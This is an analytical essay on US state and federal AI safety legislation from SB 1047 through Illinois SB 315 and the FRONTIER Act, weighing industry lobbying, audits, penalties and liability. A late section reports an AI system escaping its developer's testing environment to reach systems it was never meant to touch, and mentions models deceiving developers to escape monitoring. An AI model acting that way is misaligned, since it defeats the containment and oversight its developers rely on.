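Much of the campaign against the bill came from people who would have had no duties under it. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter circulated by Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with many AI investments, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's technological lead. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote on behalf of open-source developers. Three members of Congress from the San Francisco area, Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also campaigned against the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford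 professor and a pioneer of image recognition, opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, supported it.

Olson's theory that people organise when they have a lot at stake does not predict this very well. Part of the explanation is that some of these people had an indirect stake. Start-ups build products on models that Meta gives away. Investors own shares in companies that might one day be large enough to be covered, or that hope to be bought by one that is. The line between covered companies and everyone else was also blurred in places. Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance, which objected on behalf of open development and start-ups.

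Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a group that backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the industry had mobilised a network of AI companies. Klein thought the resulting campaign was out of proportion to public opinion, since polls showed broad support for AI safety rules.

Some of the alarm about SB 1047 was mistaken. The founders' letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. This warning came from a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or test results. The bill's final text no longer mentions perjury.

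### The case against the bill

The most serious objection concerned open models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. One that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can do neither, and anyone can retrain a copy to remove the safeguards. SB 1047 generally held the original developer responsible for taking care over such copies, unless someone else had retrained them on a very large scale. Meta might therefore have been unable to lawfully release a model that could help build a weapon once its safeguards were removed. Supporters could answer that nobody should publish such a model, but the bill still placed a heavier burden on open developers than on closed ones, and there was no accepted test of whether Meta had taken enough care.

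Start-ups could reasonably fear losing free models as a result. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The best open models are now Chinese, although the bill never took effect.

In a related objection, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the shutdown rule would require developers to build a kill switch into their models, which is incompatible with giving them away. That was a fair reading of an early draft. In June the privacy committee limited the rule to copies that the developer controls, which should have ended the objection.

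The main threshold was less of a concern for small developers. A state agency could revise the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million minimum. The June text left a gap, however, because its threshold for fine-tuning had no dollar minimum. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost $30 million. If computing then became ten times cheaper, reaching it would cost $3 million, which a well-funded start-up could spend. In August legislators added a minimum of $10 million, which closed most of the gap.

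Many opponents thought the law should regulate what people do with a model, rather than the model itself. The Chamber held that liability belongs with the user who intends harm. Anthropic gave the best reply in its July letter. It argued that nobody blames a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on it, because the manufacturer could not have prevented that, but a developer can train a model to refuse. This reply is weaker for open models, because users can undo the training. A rule about uses would also do little to stop someone building a weapon, who is already breaking the law.

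Lofgren said companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from Californians. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she cited Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. Wiener answered that people in technology had wrongly predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law.

### The amendments of August 2024

Anthropic's July letter is unusually useful evidence because it lists what a company covered by the bill found expensive or dangerous in it, and what that company could accept. Anthropic proposed that large developers publish a safety protocol without the state dictating its contents. Before any disaster, the state would mainly punish developers for failing to publish or follow their protocol, or for lying about it. After a disaster, a developer with a poor protocol would share the liability.

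Legislators adopted perhaps half of the changes Anthropic requested. They abolished the proposed Frontier Model Division, a regulator that would have issued guidance and accredited auditors, though some of its powers went to an existing agency. They removed rules on how developers price their services, sharply limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and told courts to weigh the quality of a developer's protocol. They did not adopt the 15-day period Anthropic wanted for reporting incidents, or remove the requirement that cloud providers check their customers. The whistleblower rules still covered contractors' employees, a group Anthropic had thought could include food delivery workers.

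These concessions changed hardly anyone's position except Anthropic's. OpenAI's letter of opposition has the same date as Anthropic's cautious approval. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained. California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Amendments could not make opponents who held that view neutral, and Wiener had weakened the bill without reducing the pressure on the governor.

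### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe. He also said that a California-only law might well be warranted, which amounted to rejecting OpenAI's main argument. He objected to the bill's design. Because it covered only the most expensive models, he argued, it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any framework had to rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

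Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms do conflict, and Newsom's signing of SB 53 casts doubt on how much either mattered. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, takes no more account of how people use a model, and applies most of its duties to fewer companies. Regulating by size was therefore probably not Newsom's main objection to SB 1047.

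In his message, the governor also wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that curbing innovation was a danger. In May 2024 he had warned at an AI event against over-regulating and chasing "a shiny object". He probably already shared the opponents' worry about the state's economy when he heard their warnings.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 requires developers to describe their safety work publicly but does not prescribe how they do that work. Large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish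 a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and periodically send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts about each model.

The bill kept several other parts of SB 1047 in a milder form. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The bill protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger, but it does not protect contractors. It also kept CalCompute.

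SB 53 left out SB 1047's expensive duties. It has no compulsory testing to a legal standard, no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model and no duties for cloud providers. It also creates no new board. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation would have been a hundred times as large, before any damages.

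Some of this softening came late. In July 2025 the bill passed the Assembly's privacy committee 10 to 0 with outside audits starting in 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. By September, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and raised the threshold to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

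The Senate's vote of 37 to 0, listed at the top of that analysis, is weak evidence of support for the transparency duties, because Wiener did not add them until July, after the vote. The bill then consisted of CalCompute and the whistleblower rules. Senate committees had approved it between March and May without a single no vote (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), and the floor vote followed soon afterwards. The committee's later vote of 10 to 0 is better evidence, because the text by then included the transparency duties.

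Anthropic now supported the bill outright. It wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without such a law companies might be tempted to cut back their safety work to compete. Anthropic therefore had a commercial motive as well as a public-interest one, though SB 53, like the chatbot law SB 1119, has a revenue threshold that spares smaller rivals most of the burden.

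SB 53 was also weaker than what Anthropic had said was necessary. It closely resembles the first two parts of the company's July 2024 proposal, a published safety protocol and penalties for dishonesty, but omits the third, liability after a disaster. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned Newsom that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 addresses this only in part, by fining companies that break their own promises, so a company can still reduce its risk of a fine by promising little.

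No developer of frontier models appears among the registered opponents of SB 53, though companies can object through their trade associations, and the committee cautioned that some positions might be out of date. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, opposed SB 53 "unless amended" and thanked Wiener for the improvements. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed both bills. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that California accept compliance with federal or European commitments in place of its own rules. OpenAI was asking for much less than it had a year earlier, when it wanted states not to regulate frontier safety.

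The trade associations' remaining complaints included the fine, which they thought excessive for a paperwork error, and the lack of a 60-day period to correct mistakes. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers, whose models they said could be just as dangerous. In 2024 the opponents' most prominent warning had been that regulation would crush small developers. The associations said their position had not changed, and the point has merit, but extending SB 53 to start-ups seems unlikely to have won over the founders who had signed the Y Combinator letter.

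### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by large majorities in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It was stricter in that it gave them 72 hours to report an incident and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same maximums that SB 1047's percentages would have set for a model that cost $100 million to train.

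New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it in the next session, an arrangement that governors there often use to negotiate changes after both houses have voted. She signed it about a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and technology trade associations and investors had lobbied against the bill. The agreed changes cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and replaced a threshold based on training costs with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Hochul kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's, but much closer to it than to the bill legislators originally passed.

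| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Same compute threshold; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As passed: over $100 million spent on training. As amended: over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, tests before release, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model | Publish a safety framework. As passed, also no release at unreasonable risk |
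| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | As passed: $10 million, then $30 million. As amended: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Opponents | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, investors, start-ups, trade associations, members of Congress | Trade associations | Trade associations and investors |
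| Result | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed with amendments, December 2025 |

### What else changed between 2024 and 2025

The cheaper bill met less opposition and became law, as the cost explanation predicts. But in 2025 Newsom also had an expert working group, which he had lacked a year earlier. On the day of the veto, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

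The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and drew a comparison with the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking. It also favoured compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, wider protection for whistleblowers, and independent evaluation of safety practices. Wiener based the transparency duties of SB 53 on these recommendations. Newsom's own experts had supplied an empirical basis for such a bill, so he could hardly object that it lacked one.

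The report may well explain why Newsom was willing to sign a frontier bill at all, but it does not explain which provisions survived. The experts had stressed independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits after industry objected. This is better evidence for the importance of cost than the contrast between the two bills, because it happened within a single bill over a few weeks, under the same governor and with the same report available. (Audits returned in a later Illinois bill, SB 315.) The experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, but legislators kept one and raised it. In doing so they also ignored the trade associations, perhaps because they remembered how loudly the start-ups had protested in 2024.

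Companies' practices had also changed. By mid-2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, but some had not yet done so. By September 2025, Anthropic could name Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as developers with practices similar to its own. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way of writing such voluntary commitments into law. Most leading developers had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which involves much of the same paperwork. A requirement to publish a framework therefore cost companies less in 2025 than it would have a year earlier, and the same text might have met more resistance in 2024. This is consistent with the cost explanation, but part of the fall in cost did not result from Wiener's drafting.

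The two bills are also not independent of each other. Wiener had lost once and had good reason to accept less the second time. SB 53 also looked moderate partly by comparison with SB 1047, and if California had never debated the stricter bill, the trade associations might have fought the milder one much harder. Because the release ban, the shutdown rule and the open-ended damages were all dropped at once, we cannot tell from comparing the bills which of them the companies most wanted removed.

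The cost explanation also fits the governors much better than the legislators. The California and New York legislatures passed bills with heavy duties and large penalties despite organised opposition, and the companies got most of what they wanted only when the bills reached Governors Newsom and Hochul. A governor answers for the whole state's economy, and companies can focus their lobbying on that one person. Legislators can vote for a popular safety bill and leave the governor to worry about whether companies will move away.

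## Outside audits and testing before release

California legislators removed outside audits from SB 53, and from the state's first chatbot law, after companies objected. In 2026, however, Illinois passed a frontier AI law that requires yearly audits, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state senate approved it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May. The house passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier models, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

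### What the auditors check

Apart from the audits, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It has California's thresholds and publication duties, and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to register with the state from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. A company whose revenue passes $500 million after that has 90 days to hire an auditor.

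The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules. The developer's framework must cover the subjects the law lists (among them the theft of model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company), and the developer must follow the framework and publish the required reports. The auditor must also describe any material departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, though the auditor presumably still wants to keep the developer as a client.

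The audit does not determine whether a model is safe. Each developer sets its own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous capability, so a company with lax thresholds could pass its audit and release a dangerous model. Neither the auditor nor the state can stop a release. The developer may ban note-taking and make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises. It must publish the audit report within 30 days but can redact it to protect trade secrets and security, and the copy that the attorney general can request may also be incomplete.

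The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the larger sum is 0.6 percent of a year's income. Individuals cannot sue under the law. (Illinois legislators took up developers' liability in a separate bill, SB 3444.)

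A developer might not bother to fight an audit requirement because the campaign could cost more than it would be expected to save. As a rough example, if an audit costs $2 million a year, defeating the requirement would save the company $10 million over five years. A $1 million campaign would then pay for itself only if it raised the chance of defeat by more than ten percentage points. SB 1047 set no upper limit on damages, so the same campaign against it could have been worthwhile with a far smaller effect.

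### Two weeks in May

The bill also moved fast. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced it on 13 May, and both houses had passed it by 27 May. She did not need to introduce a new bill, because a floor amendment replaced the entire text of one introduced in January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. By contrast, opponents of SB 1047 had a whole summer to collect signatures and recruit members of Congress.

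Two industry groups did object in Illinois. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. TechNet, the trade association that had fought audits in California, complained that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. John Curran, the Republican leader in the senate, said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

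Legislators addressed part of this objection within a week. They specified who may carry out an audit and what it must include, added protection for confidential information, moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, and clarified that the bill created no new right to sue. Suggestions for these changes came from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI (a nonprofit that wants stricter rules), Anthropic and Republican senators. TechNet still objected, but most Republicans voted for the bill.

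Kudon's complaint about cost does not fit the text, because startups below $500 million in revenue never need an audit. There was some basis for the related fear that a startup adapting a large open model might count as a frontier developer, since the definition includes the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes. Such a company would have to report incidents to the state and publish a short description of its model, but the law's main civil penalties apply only to large developers. Kudon's stronger point was that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. The law does not raise the figure automatically, so it will probably cover more companies each year. Ball gave the same warning about fixed compute thresholds.

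In New York, companies won their largest concessions after the legislature voted, when Governor Hochul negotiated amendments. Nothing similar happened in Illinois, where Governor Pritzker had committed to signing the bill by early June. At the signing, he attacked Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation and said that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald.

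### Why OpenAI supported the bill

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. This was a change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic had already supported SB 53.

Low cost explains part of it. By 2026 OpenAI already published a framework, and California's law required it to. Illinois added little except the audit, a registration form and a share of the state's administrative costs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that modest bills close to what companies already do have become law, while the strictest have failed. But yearly audits were a new expense, and a month earlier an industry coalition had called the audits in California's chatbot bill expensive and ineffective. Low cost is also a stronger reason for a company to stay quiet than to send someone to testify.

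OpenAI explained that it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. According to Schweikert, Illinois legislators were pursuing a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. The idea is that if several large states adopt nearly the same law, developers can follow one set of rules everywhere, later states can copy it, and Congress can use it as a model for a federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that California, New York and Illinois had in effect created such a standard. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, if the state finds them equivalent and they include independent audits.

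The wish for one standard fits OpenAI's record fairly well. In 2024 it objected to a patchwork of state laws, when it was still possible that no state would pass a law. By May 2026 two states had passed laws and Congress had not, so the realistic choice was between similar state laws and different ones.

The audits fit this explanation less well, because they made Illinois's law different from those of the other two states. Kudon complained that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework. Levi and colleagues described the law as adding to a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine concluded the opposite. OpenAI may not have minded much, because a company that meets the strictest of three similar laws will mostly satisfy the others too. The audits also would not begin for another year and a half, by which time Congress might have replaced all three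 laws.

The large companies may also have wanted to burden their rivals, but OpenAI seems more likely to have testified because it wanted a common standard and could accept one that cost little. The lobbying in Illinois, unlike that over SB 1047, did fit the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, with two leading developers in favour and a startup coalition against. A fixed cost also weighs more on a smaller company. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 percent of revenue from a firm earning $500 million but only 0.01 percent from one earning $20 billion. Still, 0.4 percent is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market, and the startups that complained would pay nothing unless they grew very large.

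### Voluntary tests and a forced withdrawal

In Washington, the proposals that moved most easily in 2026 required nothing of developers. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre, part of the Commerce Department, runs voluntary model tests with companies. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. It currently has no statute of its own, so a later administration could reorganise or close it. The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year through 2032.

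That comes to about six cents per American a year, and no company would have to pay. Researchers and developers who want a competent federal testing office would gain the most, so this is close to client politics. Most of the other AI bills before the committee that day also passed unanimously. They funded training and research, or directed a federal agency to develop voluntary guidelines.

Some of this unanimity came from postponing disagreements. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew one that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted a bill on data centres to cover the effects of their energy and water use on nearby communities. She said the Republican majority threatened to pull the bill if she offered the change.

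President Trump also chose a voluntary approach. In early June he signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reported that OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

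Keeping a product off the market for 19 days can cost far more than an audit. If two models together brought in $10 million a day, the loss would be $190 million, more than sixty times the largest single fine in Illinois. Wilson's theory would predict fierce opposition to a bill that gave officials this power, but the department already had it, so there was no bill to oppose. The cost also fell on one company, while its competitors may have gained customers. A developer that saw this happen may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" review, so the order could have more force in practice than its wording suggests.

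### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The sponsors then moved the rules on frontier models into a separate bill and narrowed the draft's override of state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, had criticised the draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date (statement collected by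 Capitol Releases).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a framework and commission a yearly audit, much as Illinois does. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. All the companies in the table have also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

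| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Who checks | Independent third party | Independent third party | Organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
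| What they check | Compliance with the law's transparency rules and the company's own framework | Compliance with the company's own framework | Whether safeguards are good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Continuously |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

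The federal bill counts spending because a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it sells much. A company that had spent $3 billion but earned only $100 million would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one. The federal penalties are also much heavier, and a developer that delayed its audit by 30 days could owe $30 million. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, their developers could fall below the thresholds.

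Verification goes much further than an audit, because an outsider would judge the safeguards themselves. But the standard is loose. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, and the benefits of a popular model could easily exceed that. Much would therefore depend on the verifiers, whom the developers would choose and pay. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The verifiers resemble the certified private bodies that Ball proposed, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits in return.

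The bill would also let the government block a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

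This looks like the kind of power that large developers fought in SB 1047, but after June they might see some advantage in it. The procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this would have protected Anthropic, because the Commerce Department acted under export-control law and could perhaps do so again for a different stated reason. Developers would also get a single national rule, since the bill would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois on audits, transparency and incident reports. Verification and emergency orders are entrepreneurial politics, since they burden a few companies to protect the public. The override gives those companies something they have long wanted, and the sponsors may need to offer it to keep them from opposing the whole bill.

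### An escape from a test environment

An incident in July involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave the sponsors an example. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was evidently referring to it when she said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached "systems it was never supposed to touch". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) also quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, who called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

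Houchin argued that such an incident should not be kept secret, but under the Illinois law it might be. Developers there must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt.

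The escape has had a modest effect on legislation. According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, it led Subramanyam to seek new language on containing models and a committee vote in September. It did not prompt the bill itself, whose parent draft was already seven weeks old. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action at the start of September.

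Bills that had cleared committee were also stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The bill on the standards centre was presumably one of them. The day before, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

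A unanimous committee vote does not oblige House leaders to find time for a bill, and they had earlier found none for the deepfake bill that the Senate passed without objection. The FRONTIER Act's lack of progress by September is therefore poor evidence that companies were blocking it. It is also early to judge the effect of the July incident, since Congress took most of a year to pass the car safety law after Nader's book appeared. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the November elections, a "relatively toothless" bill on how data centres affect household electricity prices.

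## Liability for harm caused by AI

California, New York and Illinois leave enforcement of their frontier AI laws to their attorneys general. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the enforcement rules as nearly identical. The state can fine a developer, but none of the three laws gives an injured person a new right to sue. Legislators have also considered bills that would make it easier or harder for victims to sue developers, but most of the broad ones have failed.

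Most accident lawsuits are about negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show carelessness. In product cases, it is usually enough to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A liability shield blocks some claims even when the victim could prove negligence.

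If an amateur uses a model to make a nerve agent and kills 200 people, whether the developer has to pay damages depends on the liability rule and on what the developer did beforehand. The last row of the table shows a liability shield for developers that met its conditions, which Illinois legislators considered in 2026.

| | Developer ran every reasonable test | Developer carelessly skipped a test | Developer knew of the danger and ignored it |
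|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| Strict liability | Pays if the model was defective | Pays if the model was defective | Pays if the model was defective |
| Illinois shield | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

### Why lawsuits worry developers more than fines

A legislature sets the maximum fine in advance, but damages depend on how many people were hurt, how many of them sue and how a jury interprets the company's internal emails. The court may also add punitive damages.

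If a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of paying the largest fine in the Illinois audit law, $3 million, its expected cost from the fine is $300,000 a year. If it also has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, its expected cost from the lawsuit is $10 million a year, about 33 times as much. The fine would have the higher expected cost only if the yearly chance of losing the lawsuit fell below 3 in 10,000.

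A law that blocked such lawsuits would save this developer $50 million over five years. A $1 million campaign for the law would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of passage by more than two percentage points. Removing the fine would save only $1.5 million over the same period, so a campaign of the same size would have to raise the chance of success by 67 points.

The 1 percent figure is invented, and nobody has good data on the real one. If it were 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of the judgment would be only $100,000 a year, less than the fine. But any large developer can afford a $3 million fine, while a $1 billion judgment could bankrupt a young company, so a cautious board would pay far more than the expected cost to remove that risk.

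In practice, a company can pay damages only up to the value of what it owns. If victims win $50 billion from a company worth $5 billion, the shareholders lose $5 billion and most of the damages go unpaid. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters a developer least from causing the worst disasters, because damages beyond the company's worth add nothing to its losses. PPC Land (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI has suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to work out how large the risks are.

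### The shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February 2026. The bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

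To qualify for the liability shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on the model's test results. The shield would not cover harm the developer had caused intentionally or recklessly. A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference between that model's capabilities or risks and those of a model it had already evaluated.

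The conditions would have required very little of a large developer. One that already had a similar protocol could have met them by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. Complying with a similar law in another state would also have counted. OpenAI already had to comply with California's SB 53, so it could probably have obtained the liability shield without writing anything new.

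The protection also had odd effects. Families could sue a careless developer if its model helped someone kill 90 people with a nerve agent and seriously injure nobody else, but not if it helped kill 110. The developer had to follow its protocol only until release, so on a literal reading it could stop monitoring for misuse the next day and still be protected.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quoted two law professors who thought the bill required far too little. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in very dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who had worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

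SB 3444 would mainly have protected developers that had not taken reasonable care, because careful developers already have a good defence against a negligence claim. There is still a case for some kind of liability shield. Illinois had no frontier law when Cunningham filed the bill, and offering protection from lawsuits was one way to get developers to publish their plans without forcing them. A developer also has limited control over what a criminal does with its model. These arguments would support a shield limited to developers that took reasonable care.

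### What SB 3261 would have done

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly the day before. The bill covered large frontier developers and also companies with at least $25 million in revenue that run a chatbot with a million monthly users. Both groups would have had to publish and follow a safety plan and report serious incidents, including the death or injury of a child, within 15 days. Large frontier developers would also have needed a yearly audit and could not have used or released a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

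SB 3261 would have required companies to plan for the risk of a model causing a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Munis overstated the bill by reporting that developers would be liable for those harms. Only the attorney general could have gone to court over a violation, for at most $1 million from a large frontier developer or $50,000 from a chatbot company. The lower maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a chatbot company that takes in $25 million a year. A bereaved family would have had no new claim, though it could still have sued for negligence and might have used a broken safety plan as evidence.

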